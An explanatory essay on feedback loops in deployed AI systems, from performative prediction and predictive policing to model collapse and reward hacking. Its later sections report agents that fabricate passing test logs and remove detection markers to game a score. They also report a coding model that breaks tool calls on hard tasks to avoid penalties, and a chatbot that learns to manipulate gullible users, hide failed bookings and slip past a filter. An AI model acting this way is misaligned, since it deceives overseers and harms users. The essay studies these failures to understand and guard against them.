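A test on a copy of the shop shows what the agent does with its notes, but not how customers respond. Their response matters for the argument's first premise, that the AI's actions change the telemetry it later reads. Such a loop can be harmless, because it settles if each change to the system causes a smaller change in the next round. It runs away if each change causes a larger one. For simple systems, mathematicians can work out which will happen, and some of their results are more reassuring than the premise suggests.

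### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Performativity is the effect of a deployed model on the data that engineers later use to judge or retrain it. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast can still come true after publication if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast.

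Suppose the shop shows customers waiting for support a forecast of their wait. Without a forecast, the wait is 14 minutes. Each minute displayed leads some customers to give up, which shortens the real wait by 0.4 minutes. The shop starts with a forecast of zero and retrains every night on that day's waits. Its forecasts run 14, 8.4, 10.6, 9.7, 10.1 and settle at 10, the one forecast that comes true when customers see it. This is a stable point, meaning that retraining on the data it produces doesn't change it. If customers were less patient and each minute displayed cut the real wait by 1.2 minutes, the forecast would alternate between 14 and 0 forever.

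Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that set up the modern theory, describe retraining as a rule for getting from one version to the next:

$$R_t(\theta)=\text{average of }\ell(\theta,z)\text{ over data }z\text{ from }\mathcal{D}(\theta_t),\qquad R_t(\theta_{t+1})=\min_{\theta}R_t(\theta).$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the version in use, $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$ is the distribution of data that appears while it is in use, $\ell$ is the loss, a penalty for errors, and $R_t(\theta)$ is the average loss that version $\theta$ would have on those data. Engineers take the data that the current version produced and pick whichever version would have fitted it best. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to a single stable point if

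$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{L}.$$

- $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data: how far they move when the model changes by one unit. For the support queue it is 0.4.
- $L$ is how strongly a shift in the data pulls on the model during training.
- $\gamma$ is how sharply the loss curves upward around the best fit, and so how firmly the data hold the model in place.

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon L/\gamma$. The support queue uses squared error, for which $L$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so the condition is that $\varepsilon$ stays below 1. Perdomo and colleagues also show that if any one of the assumptions fails, there are cases where retraining never converges. The loss of a large neural network does not curve upward everywhere, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a language model. It still identifies a useful quantity to measure, which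 is how much a system's readings move when the system changes.

### Taming a strong loop

Many real loops seem too strong to meet this condition. For example, a video site puts the videos it expects people to watch at the top of the page, and people watch what is at the top. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) works out what retraining does when the model's own influence is large.

Write $f^*$ for the stable signal, the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video. Write $f_t$ for the current prediction of how long people will watch. Suppose the average watch time is

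$$m=\alpha f^*+\beta f_t,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the signal and $\beta$ the strength of the feedback. The site retrains with squared error plus a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions, so for each video it looks for the number $a$ that minimises

$$(a-m)^2+\delta a^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $a=m/(1+\delta)$, and therefore

$$f_{t+1}=\frac{\alpha f^*+\beta f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

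The table starts from a prediction of zero, with $\alpha=1$, and gives each prediction as a multiple of the stable signal.

| Retraining round | $\beta=0.5$, $\delta=0$ | $\beta=1.2$, $\delta=0$ | $\beta=1.2$, $\delta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 | 1.63 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 25.96 | 2.98 |
| Long run | 2 | Grows without limit | 3.33 |

In the first column, each round adds half as much as the one before, and the prediction settles at twice the signal. In the second, each round adds 1.2 times as much as the one before, so the prediction never settles. The penalty in the third column divides every step by 1.5, which reduces the growth factor from 1.2 to 0.8. In general, the loop settles when the size of $\beta$ is less than $1+\delta$, and the prediction ends up at $\alpha/(1+\delta-\beta)$ times the signal. Operators can therefore make feedback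 of any strength settle by applying enough damping.

They can also measure how much they need. In the second column, the prediction rose by 1.2 between the first and second rounds and by 1.44 between the second and third. The ratio of these increases, 1.2, is $\beta$. Three successive versions are enough to detect a runaway loop long before the tenth, unless the signal or the feedback changes over time.

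A site that only ranks videos needs the order of its predictions, not their size. Hardt shows that if such a site rescales its predictions to a fixed overall size after every round, they converge on the direction of the stable signal, however strong the positive feedback is. Even if a click is 90% the result of display position and 10% of quality, repeated retraining with this rescaling eventually ranks by quality.

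This result counts against the claim that a system learning from its own effects must drift, but it assumes that feedback is equally strong for every video. Suppose video A has a quality of 1 and feedback of 0.2, while video B has a quality of 0.8 but a thumbnail that people click whenever they see it, so its feedback is 0.6. Without a damping penalty, A settles at $1/0.8=1.25$ and B at $0.8/0.4=2$, so the worse video ranks higher. A penalty of 0.5 still leaves B ahead, while a penalty of 2 puts A first. Hardt's formulas cover uneven feedback and predict these rankings, but they don't give an operator a way to tell that the order is wrong.

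A stable signal is only one that the model does not influence. Retraining would find it whether it was the quality of a video or a taste for lurid titles that people had before the site existed.

### A settled loop can still be a bad one

At a stable point, nothing in the data favors changing the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore compare stable points to echo chambers. The checkout agent with its thirty-second time limit would have reached a stable point, because every reading it checks supports keeping that limit.

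A stable point need not give the lowest loss either. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to a bank that charges more to people it expects to default. Suppose that without any forecasts, 70% of one group of borrowers would default and 30% of another. Suppose also that higher charges make default more likely, so that for every ten points the bank's forecast is above or below 50%, the real rate moves two points in the same direction. Retraining settles on forecasts of 75% and 25%, which match the resulting default rates.

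The version with the lowest loss forecasts about 83% and 17%, but the real rates are then about 77% and 23%. It is wrong by more than six points on each group, yet its overall squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its exaggerated forecasts push the borrowers' outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict. A model can lower its loss by fitting the data as they are, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by changing the data so that they are easier to predict, which they call steering.

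The convergence results concern learning. In Hardt's recursion, each version fits the latest data, and no step involves a search for predictions that would push viewers in a useful direction. A planner that compares actions by their effect on telemetry does perform such a search, and it may find ways to raise the measured score that do not serve the score's purpose, which is called reward hacking. Damping the predictor does not rule this out.

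### Loops with no stable version

Some loops have no stable point. Suppose a navigation app forecasts congestion on a bridge, from 0 for empty to 1 for jammed. If the forecast is one half or more, drivers go elsewhere and the bridge stays empty. If it is lower, they all take the bridge and it jams. No forecast is correct, and an app that retrains each night on that day's traffic alternates between forecasting 0 and 1, wrong by the largest possible margin every day.

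Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, get around this by letting the operator use several versions. An algorithm's regret is its total loss over time minus the total loss of the best single version chosen in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks to zero. Farina and Perdomo prove that if the operator picks at random among all the versions such an algorithm has produced, the mixture is stable, meaning that no single version would have done better on the data that results from using the mixture.

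The result holds however strongly or abruptly people respond, because no-regret guarantees already hold against an opponent who sees each version and then chooses the most damaging data. A public that reacts to forecasts is a milder case. The result also extends to several companies whose models affect the same people, and to data that depend on every version released so far.

For the bridge, retraining on all past days instead of only the latest is enough to make the forecasts settle. If the first forecast is 0, the next ones are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching one half, which is also the best single forecast for this bridge.

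Methods such as gradient descent have no regret when the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, and Farina and Perdomo suggest that this explains why common training methods don't usually produce runaway loops. But large neural networks do not have convex losses, so a planner built on one would need its own proof of low regret. Choosing at random among old versions could also bring back one that a company replaced because it was unsafe. The guarantee again covers only stability, and Farina and Perdomo point to known worst cases in which a stable solution has the highest loss of any available.

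### Patrols that follow their own records

In the examples so far, the model receives the outcome of everything it predicts. Police forecasting software does not, because it learns from crime records, and officers add many of those records in the places where the software sent them.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes the loop with an urn of coloured balls. The urn starts with one red ball for every recorded crime in area A and one black ball for every recorded crime in area B. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the only officer to the area matching its colour, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in.

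Suppose a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. A split in proportion to crime would send the officer to B on 52% of days. In the urn, the chance of adding a red ball for A is the red share times 10%, and the chance of adding a black ball for B is the black share times 11%. B's higher crime rate gives it a small advantage, which grows as more visits produce more records and more records bring more visits. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the officer goes only to B. If the two areas have identical crime rates, the split settles at a random value whose odds depend on the urn's starting records, so the software never learns that the areas are the same.

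The urn can take a very long time to reach its long-run state. If each area starts with 100 records, B typically gets about 60% of the visits by the time it has 10,000 records, and about 70% by the time it has a million. Real systems discard old records, which keeps the pool small and lets each new record count for more. In simulations of two Oakland neighbourhoods, with 1% of the records expiring each day, the urn converged over 1,000 simulated days on sending all patrols to the busier one. A proportionate split would have sent 57% there.

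Crime reports from residents help a great deal because they do not depend on where officers go. If residents report at the true rate and their reports carry half the weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier neighbourhood about 60% of patrols, three percentage points too many. But in a simulation of PredPol, a commercial forecasting product, forecasts varied widely from run to run, and the system remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reports from residents.

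The loop can be corrected by discarding records in proportion to patrols. If the software sends officers to A on nine days in ten and to B on the tenth, this means discarding nine-tenths of the crimes they find in A and one-tenth of those they find in B. The share of days patrolled times the share of finds kept is then the same for both areas (9/10 × 1/10 for A and 1/10 × 9/10 for B), so the rate at which an area's records enter the data depends on its crime and not on its patrols. With this change, the urn converges to the true ratio and the simulated PredPol hovers around it. Operators can filter the incoming records this way without changing the software.

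This correction is related to the inverse propensity weighting that the shop could use on its old repair logs, and it has the same weakness, because there are no records to reweight from an area that officers never visit. Ensign and colleagues also assume that officers and residents record crime at its true rate, but they note considerable evidence that reporting is uneven. If it is, the correction may not work. They prove their results for two areas and test them only in simulation, so the size of the effect in a working police force is unknown.

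The same loop can arise in software maintenance. Suppose the shop's agent inspects each service in proportion to the faults it has recorded there, and turns on detailed logging wherever it finds a fault. The payment service soon has the longest fault list, partly because it has the most detailed logs. To correct for this, the shop would have to log how often the agent inspected each service. Customer complaints could serve the same purpose as residents' reports, as long as the agent doesn't control which complaints it receives.

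### Old readings and old plans

Delay can destabilise a loop that would otherwise settle. Perdomo and colleagues' condition assumes that people respond only to the version now in use. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) studies populations whose behaviour also depends on their past, for example because some loan applicants hear about a bank's new rules later than others.

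In one of their examples, the data depend equally on the new version and on the previous round's data, each with strength $\varepsilon$. The memoryless condition allows any $\varepsilon$ below 1. With memory, the change from one version to the next is $2\varepsilon$ times the change before it, so retraining converges only if $\varepsilon$ is below one half. At 0.6, the loop meets the memoryless condition, but the changes between versions grow by 20% each round. One remedy is to keep each version in place until people have finished reacting to it before retraining. Brown and colleagues prove that this works under suitable conditions, though retraining without waiting often converges in fewer rounds.

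A loop can have the same trouble without any learning. Suppose a website needs ten servers and has six, and a controller adds or removes the whole difference every minute. With current readings, it reaches ten in one step. If its readings are a minute old, it adds four servers, and the next reading still shows six, so it adds four more. The count runs 6, 10, 14, 14, 10, 6, 6, 10 and never settles. With the same delay, a controller that corrects only half of the difference each minute goes 6, 8, 10, 11, 11, 10.5, 10 and settles. The smaller correction stabilizes the loop, as the penalty $\delta$ does in Hardt's recursion.

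A delay of this kind started the AWS outage of October 2025, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Customers' programs find it through DNS, which translates names into machine addresses. A program called the DNS Planner regularly wrote new plans listing the machines that should receive traffic, and three independent copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, applied them. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in force.

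Late on October 19 one Enactor ran into unusual delays. While it retried, the Planner kept producing plans, and a second Enactor applied a much newer one. The slow Enactor then reached the main address and overwrote the newer plan with its old one, because its check had been correct when it ran but was now out of date. During cleanup, the second Enactor deleted the old plan because it was many generations behind. That removed every address for the service in the Northern Virginia region and left the records in a state that no Enactor could update. Engineers had to repair them by hand, finishing at 2:25 the next morning, more than two and a half hours after the failure began.

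Then the recovery caused a loop of its own. The software that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each one, a short-term claim that it must keep renewing. It had lost many of these leases and now tried to renew them all at once. There were so many that the renewals timed out before they finished, each timeout added another attempt to the queue, and the system stopped making progress. AWS calls this congestive collapse. Engineers ended it by limiting the incoming work and restarting that software.

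Later that morning, health checks tested new machines before their network settings had arrived. The machines alternately failed and passed, and the automation kept removing working equipment and putting it back. At 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic failover. The whole event lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

No rule changed, so this was a control-loop failure that a ban on learning would not have prevented. AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also planned two forms of damping, a cap on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail and a limit on new work based on queue length.

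An AI agent may be more exposed to stale checks than the Enactors were, since it can spend minutes reading and reasoning between checking a setting and changing it. The checkout agent could confirm that the time limit is still two seconds, work on a plan for ten minutes, and then overwrite a change an engineer made in the meantime. To prevent this, the software that carries out the change would have to repeat the check as it writes the new value.

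### Training on a model's own output

A feedback loop can also arise through training data. This may have happened when OpenAI's models learned from earlier models' answers and mentioned goblins more often. Researchers call the severe form of this loop model collapse.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) explains the mechanism with rare events. Suppose one incident in 10,000 is of an unusual kind, and a model generates 5,000 incident reports to train its successor. There is a 61% chance that none describes the unusual kind. The successor's training data then contains no evidence that this kind exists, and neither does any later model's. Over many generations variety keeps shrinking, and in the limit every sample is the same.

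Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on real encyclopedia text. This lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 115 to 34. They then trained each new generation on text that the previous one had written. Without any original text in the training data, later generations predicted real text noticeably worse. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original text, quality declined only slightly.

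Whether the old data stay in the pool matters a great deal. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when generated data accumulated alongside the real data instead of replacing them. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give an exact criterion for a simple case, in which the model estimates the mean and spread of a bell curve and cannot tell real samples from generated ones. Let $r_t$ be the real share of the batch added in round $t$, and $w_t$ the fraction of the whole pool that this batch makes up. The estimates converge to the truth if and only if

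$$\sum_{t}r_t\,w_t=\infty.$$

For the estimates to converge, the total weight of fresh real data has to grow without limit. Any fixed share of real data achieves this, even 1%, and so does a share that shrinks towards zero slowly enough. If no real data arrive after the first batch, the estimates never converge, but the squared error of the mean never exceeds twice its starting value.

Learning slows when generated samples make up more than half of each batch. Below half, halving the squared error takes about twice as much data, as it would with real data alone. At 90% generated it takes 32 times as much, and at 99% about $10^{15}$ times. Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on a mixture of real and generated pictures. Any share of real pictures made the generator better than its first version, but when most of the pictures were generated, the improvement eventually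 stopped, which their theory does not predict.

Hardt reaches the same criterion for language models and explains why keeping all past data can slow correction. Suppose a tenth of each round's new data is real. If the developer trains only on the latest round, the model's gap from the truth shrinks by 10% each round and falls to a tenth of its original size in 22 rounds. If the developer keeps all past data, the same reduction takes about ten billion rounds, because early mistakes stay in the pool. These figures assume unlimited data in each round. With limited data, keeping old data protects against the loss of rare events, so the developer has to weigh this protection against slower correction.

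*Context Collapse* (2026) is more pessimistic, citing a proof that as little as 0.1% of generated data can halt a model's progress. Much depends on whether the source of the generated data improves. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, the generator learns from each round, so its errors shrink too. If a fixed share of the data comes from a model that never improves, that model's errors remain in the data however much arrives.

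In all of these results, "real" means data that the model did not influence, and production telemetry only partly qualifies. A customer's order is new information about the world, but it is not entirely independent of the model, because customers who gave up at the fifth second placed no order. The agent's summary of why an incident ended is generated data, even though it sits in the same log.

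## What happens when a production signal becomes the reward

A misleading log does limited harm while people only read it. If the agent's incident summaries are too optimistic, an engineer can compare them with the day's orders and notice the discrepancy. The harm grows once the shop starts keeping whichever version of the agent writes the most optimistic summaries.

The argument's second premise is that telemetry captures only part of what people want and that the loop keeps the versions that score better on it. The first claim is true of almost every system, but whether the second is true depends on what people do with the readings.

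### Evidence and targets

Telemetry is evidence when someone uses it to find out what is wrong, and it becomes a target when people or programs choose later versions because they improve it. The same number can be both. For example, a checkout agent might use the timeout count to find a slow query in the morning. That afternoon, it closes the incident because the count has fallen and saves a note about the remedy that lowered it. The count has then become a target, because the agent will prefer that remedy next time.

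A telemetry reading is a target if the shop would keep a change that improves the reading and nothing else.

Cursor uses its logs both as evidence and as targets. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes the company's work on the harness, meaning the instructions, tools and other software around a model. Cursor uses the logs as evidence when, once a week, an agent searches them for errors that are new or have recently spiked and writes a ticket about each, and other agents start on the fixes. Cursor also gives different versions of the harness to different users and compares the results. One measure is the Keep Rate, the share of the agent's code that is still in the user's project after a fixed time. For another, a language model reads the user's next message and treats moving on to a new feature as a sign of satisfaction and pasting in an error report as a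 sign of dissatisfaction. Engineers use these measures to decide which version to keep, so the measures are targets even though no model's weights change.

An engineer's dashboard also becomes a target if the engineer keeps the plan that looks best on it. How much this matters depends on how many plans compete and what else the engineer considers. Suppose the engineer tries ten plans that have no effect, and chance moves each plan's reading by about one point. The best of the ten will look about 1.5 points better than doing nothing. AlphaEvolve generates many candidate programs and keeps the high scorers, and Google Cloud's guide for its users, *Reward hacking prevention*, advises checking the winners on held-out data. This exposes plans that were lucky, but not plans that exploit a gap in the measurement. For example, a ten-second time limit lowers the timeout count on new data as reliably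 as on old data.

A reading can become a target within a single session, without any change to the model's weights. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent told to increase engagement on Twitter. The agent rereads its earlier tweets and makes the next ones more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. Pan and colleagues also report that neither better prompts nor larger models remove the problem.

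### Three ways to raise a signal without doing better

Suppose the shop uses three monthly figures to choose between versions of its agent: the share of incidents resolved within an hour, the engineers' average rating of the agent's reports, and the number of errors in the log. All three can improve while the checkout gets no better.

The agent can avoid cases that might lower its score. If 70 of the month's 100 incidents are easy and the agent resolves 90% of those and 30% of the 30 hard ones, it scores 72%. If it passes the hard ones to the engineers, it resolves 63 of the 70 it keeps and scores 90%. Each month's figures then favor the handovers, so the agent has reason to continue them. The shop can't just forbid handovers, since an agent that can't handle an incident should ask for help. The shop could divide by all 100 incidents instead, which gives 63%, but then the agent has a reason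 never to hand anything over.

The agent can also influence the engineers who rate it, because they read its report first. A report that ends "cause unknown, may recur" gets three stars, and one that ends "resolved, no further action needed" gets five. The agent doesn't have to intend to mislead anyone. If the shop keeps the versions with higher ratings, reassuring reports become more common whether or not the reassurance is justified.

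Finally, the agent can alter the measurement. It could crudely delete the line of code that logs timeouts. It could also log a timeout only after the last retry fails, or record it as "customer left". Both of these changes can be defended on reasonable grounds, such as reducing duplicate entries.

Cursor sorts its agent's tool errors into expected ones, such as an attempt to read a file that doesn't exist, and unknown ones, which it always treats as bugs. In one focused push, the company cut unexpected errors by a factor of ten. An agent given the same goal could meet it by relabelling errors as expected. Cursor also raises an alarm when expected errors rise far above their usual level for a given tool and model, which should expose sudden relabelling. Gradual relabelling could avoid setting off the alarm by raising the usual level over time.

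### An agent that removed the markers

An AI system has already removed logging that its evaluators relied on. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that repeatedly rewrites the code of AI coding agents, tests the results and saves them in an archive. Sakana AI, the company behind the project, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the agents' score on a standard set of software repair tasks rose from 20% to 50%.

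The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In very long sessions, they sometimes wrote out a fake tool call with invented results showing that every test passed, instead of running the tests. The invented log became part of the agent's own context, so the agent later treated its changes as tested. Telemetry that an agent can write is unreliable even when it is used only as evidence and not as a reward.

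The team asked the program to stop the model from imitating tool calls and gave it a score to improve. The agents' software wrote special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran, so the same markers in the model's own text meant it was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn one point for a log without imitations, and up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. Over 150 rounds, one line of agents reached 1.67 without gaming the score, by getting better at detecting fake calls and deleting them from the output.

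Another agent reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had stopped writing the markers that the detector looked for, although its instructions told it to leave them alone. The comment beside the new code described a switch to a structured format, which looks like ordinary tidying. The researchers caught the change because their archive recorded every modification and its ancestry. They had also hidden the scoring code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agents could see that code.

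In this run the bad remedy was very easy to find, as the argument about unsafe loops assumes. The case also shows that a plain instruction may not protect a measurement. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which cheating occurred in 80% of attempts at a task. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%. With a request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended, the rate was 95%. Chance may explain some of these differences, but neither request reduced cheating.

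### What Composer learned from its users

Cursor trains on live users, so its models can find loopholes in production. Its autocomplete model, Tab, came first and shows how much depends on the value of doing nothing. Jackson and colleagues give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept with probability $p$, the average reward for making the suggestion is

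$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25.$$

The model therefore does best by making suggestions only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor wanted it to make no suggestion in other cases, because bad suggestions distract people. Tab's live training led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate, so the number accepted stayed roughly the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main effect was that users had far fewer suggestions to reject.

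The coding agent Composer responds to users' requests, so doing nothing is much less welcome. Jackson and colleagues explain that its five-hour cycle matters because the reward is noisy even with on-policy data, and training on an older version's data would add to the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

They also report two loopholes. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to deliberately make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for them.

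The model could learn to make broken calls on hard tasks even though Cursor discarded those calls from training. Suppose, for illustration, that success earns +1 and failure −1. On a hard task with a 30% chance of success, a real attempt earns −0.4 on average, so training makes real attempts less likely. Because probabilities must add up to one, everything that training doesn't penalise becomes more likely, including broken calls. On an easy task with a 90% chance of success, a real attempt earns +0.8 on average and becomes more common. The model ends up breaking its calls only on tasks where it is likely to fail. Cursor closed the loophole by counting broken calls as negative examples.

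The second loophole was that Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants such questions when a request is vague, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of replies containing edits would have collapsed without a fix. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward, after which editing stabilised. Jackson and colleagues don't describe the quirk. One rule that would have this effect is a penalty for edits that users undo with no reward for edits they keep, since a question would then score at least as well as an edit on every task.

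Both loopholes let a model avoid cases that might score badly, which makes it harder to interpret Cursor's finding that users kept more of the updated Composer's edits and sent fewer dissatisfied messages. The share of edits that users keep goes up when a model declines the risky ones, just as the checkout agent's success rate goes up when it hands over the hard incidents. The published comparison doesn't include the number of edits each version made. The drop in dissatisfied messages counts against the explanation that Composer made fewer risky edits, though, because people who wanted code and got a question would have had reason to complain.

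GitHub had similar trouble with Copilot's autocomplete. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the original Copilot aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, which can favour many short, simple suggestions. The company therefore also began to optimise for the number of characters that users accept and keep. An early version trained by reinforcement learning then produced long completions padded with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary commentary. The released model raised accepted and kept characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. Using two measures is better than using one, but each still misses some problems.

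### Training a chatbot on simulated users

Neither company reports a model that learned to influence its users. The clearest evidence that this can happen comes from an earlier simulation, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, on the ratings of simulated users. Meta had already trained the model to behave safely, and it was almost entirely harmless before the experiment.

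In each round, the chatbot held a batch of conversations with another language model, which played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The team treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, so a batch of 160 gave ten of each. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single ratings rather than pairs of answers, to make replies like the liked ones more probable and those like the disliked ones less so. The updated chatbot held the next batch of conversations, as in Cursor's loop, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

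The team built four settings in which a user's rating and a user's interests come apart.

| Setting | Why the rating misleads | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | The user wants approval for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Help with a booking | The user can't see that the booking tool failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
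| Advice about a risky action | The user enjoys the action at first and rates the rest of the conversation more highly | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | The user likes agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. A chatbot trained only on the risky-advice setting also learned to lie about bookings. This supports the argument's third premise, that lessons carry over to new cases, although the transfer was uneven. The team got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion weights.

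### Harm to 2% of users

The results in the table assume that every user rewards bad behaviour. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people value an honest answer, so the team made only some of the users manipulable in that setting. When just 2% of users were manipulable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful habits, while behaving properly with everyone else.

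Simple arithmetic with invented ratings shows why training leads there. Suppose ordinary users give good advice 8 out of 10 and harmful encouragement 2, while manipulable users give good advice 5 and encouragement 9. With 2% of users manipulable, the average ratings are:

- good advice for everyone: 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 5 = 7.94;
- encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 9 = 2.14;
- encouragement for the manipulable users only: 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 = 8.02.

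Training for ratings favours the targeted version. The harm appears on a dashboard as a gain of 0.08 points, or 1%. Cursor's improvements of 2% to 3% are probably real, but an average gain of that size cannot show by itself that every group of users is better off.

In the main experiment the chatbot saw notes about each user, and the notes for manipulable users implied that they were gullible. Williams, Carroll and colleagues worried that this made the task too easy, so they tried other versions in which half of the users were manipulable. In one, the only clue was a favourite colour, red for manipulable users and blue for the others, and the chatbot learned to target the red group even faster than before. In another, the opening messages gave no clue, so the chatbot could tell users apart only from how they replied. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with manipulable users and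 20% of conversations with the rest.

The team ran the trained chatbots through standard public benchmarks for flattery and toxic language, but these missed the change. Scores often barely moved, and the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored no differently from the original model. This is unsurprising, since the benchmarks don't test how a chatbot responds to a gullible user who wants permission to gamble.

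Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard either. When the team asked a trained chatbot to think in a private scratchpad before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Its training had never involved a scratchpad or rewarded such reasoning.

### Safeguards that backfired

One of the two safeguards the team tried was to mix general safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They did improve the benchmark scores, which made the chatbot look safer than it was.

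The team also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tested four versions, including one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the blatant cases, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

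The most instructive failure was in the booking setting. The filter had access to the failed tool call, and its instructions explained that hiding an error from the user is deception. It stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder for users to detect than a false claim of success, which they would eventually discover when they found they had no ticket.

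GitHub's suggestions followed the same pattern when they went from too short to too long. When operators close a loophole, training shifts to the best one left, and if they use a filter, the loopholes left are necessarily those it can't detect.

### How far the simulation goes

In the experiment, a language model played the users, the booking tool always failed, and the team chose settings where it expected trouble. Williams, Carroll and colleagues set out to show that such behaviour can emerge, and did not estimate how often it does. They tested the 2% case only for therapy-style conversations. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to make the harm worse.

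No independent team seems to have repeated the experiment, and later work mostly approaches the problem in other ways. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) showed that users who can only rate answers can insert false information into a model that trains on their ratings, even with a small amount of malicious feedback. This is the reverse of the therapy result, because a few users harm everyone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured manipulation of real people in the United States, Britain and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health, but it didn't test whether training on their feedback produces manipulation.

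Some evidence from real people points the same way. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training models for the approval of human raters led the models to mislead those raters on factual and coding questions. OpenAI trained its flattering GPT-4o update partly on users' thumbs-up ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This is a correlation among a handful of cases, and nobody has shown that the training caused the chatbots' behavior.

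### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because the reward depends on every part of the production system. They argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulated workspace, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but in production, real people object when their work goes wrong, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

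The criticism of simulated workspaces is well founded. Rogero cites a June 2026 Cursor audit of Claude Opus 4.8 on a set of programming problems, in which 63% of the successful solutions came from retrieving a known answer instead of working one out. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says a model can sometimes tell it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks that earn more reward there.

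But developers can look for such tricks before release. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a "hack agent" used only to find exploits in the training environments. The team fixed the exploits and reran the agent until it found no more. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, reports that after similar repairs, attempts to tamper with the tests succeeded less often than ordinary attempts. Live users are therefore not the only source of bug reports, although a hack agent finds only the exploits it can come up with.

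Cursor's argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, a condition Jackson and colleagues state themselves. If the reward does, raising it improves the product by definition. The two sides disagree about what happens when it doesn't, and they have studied different situations.

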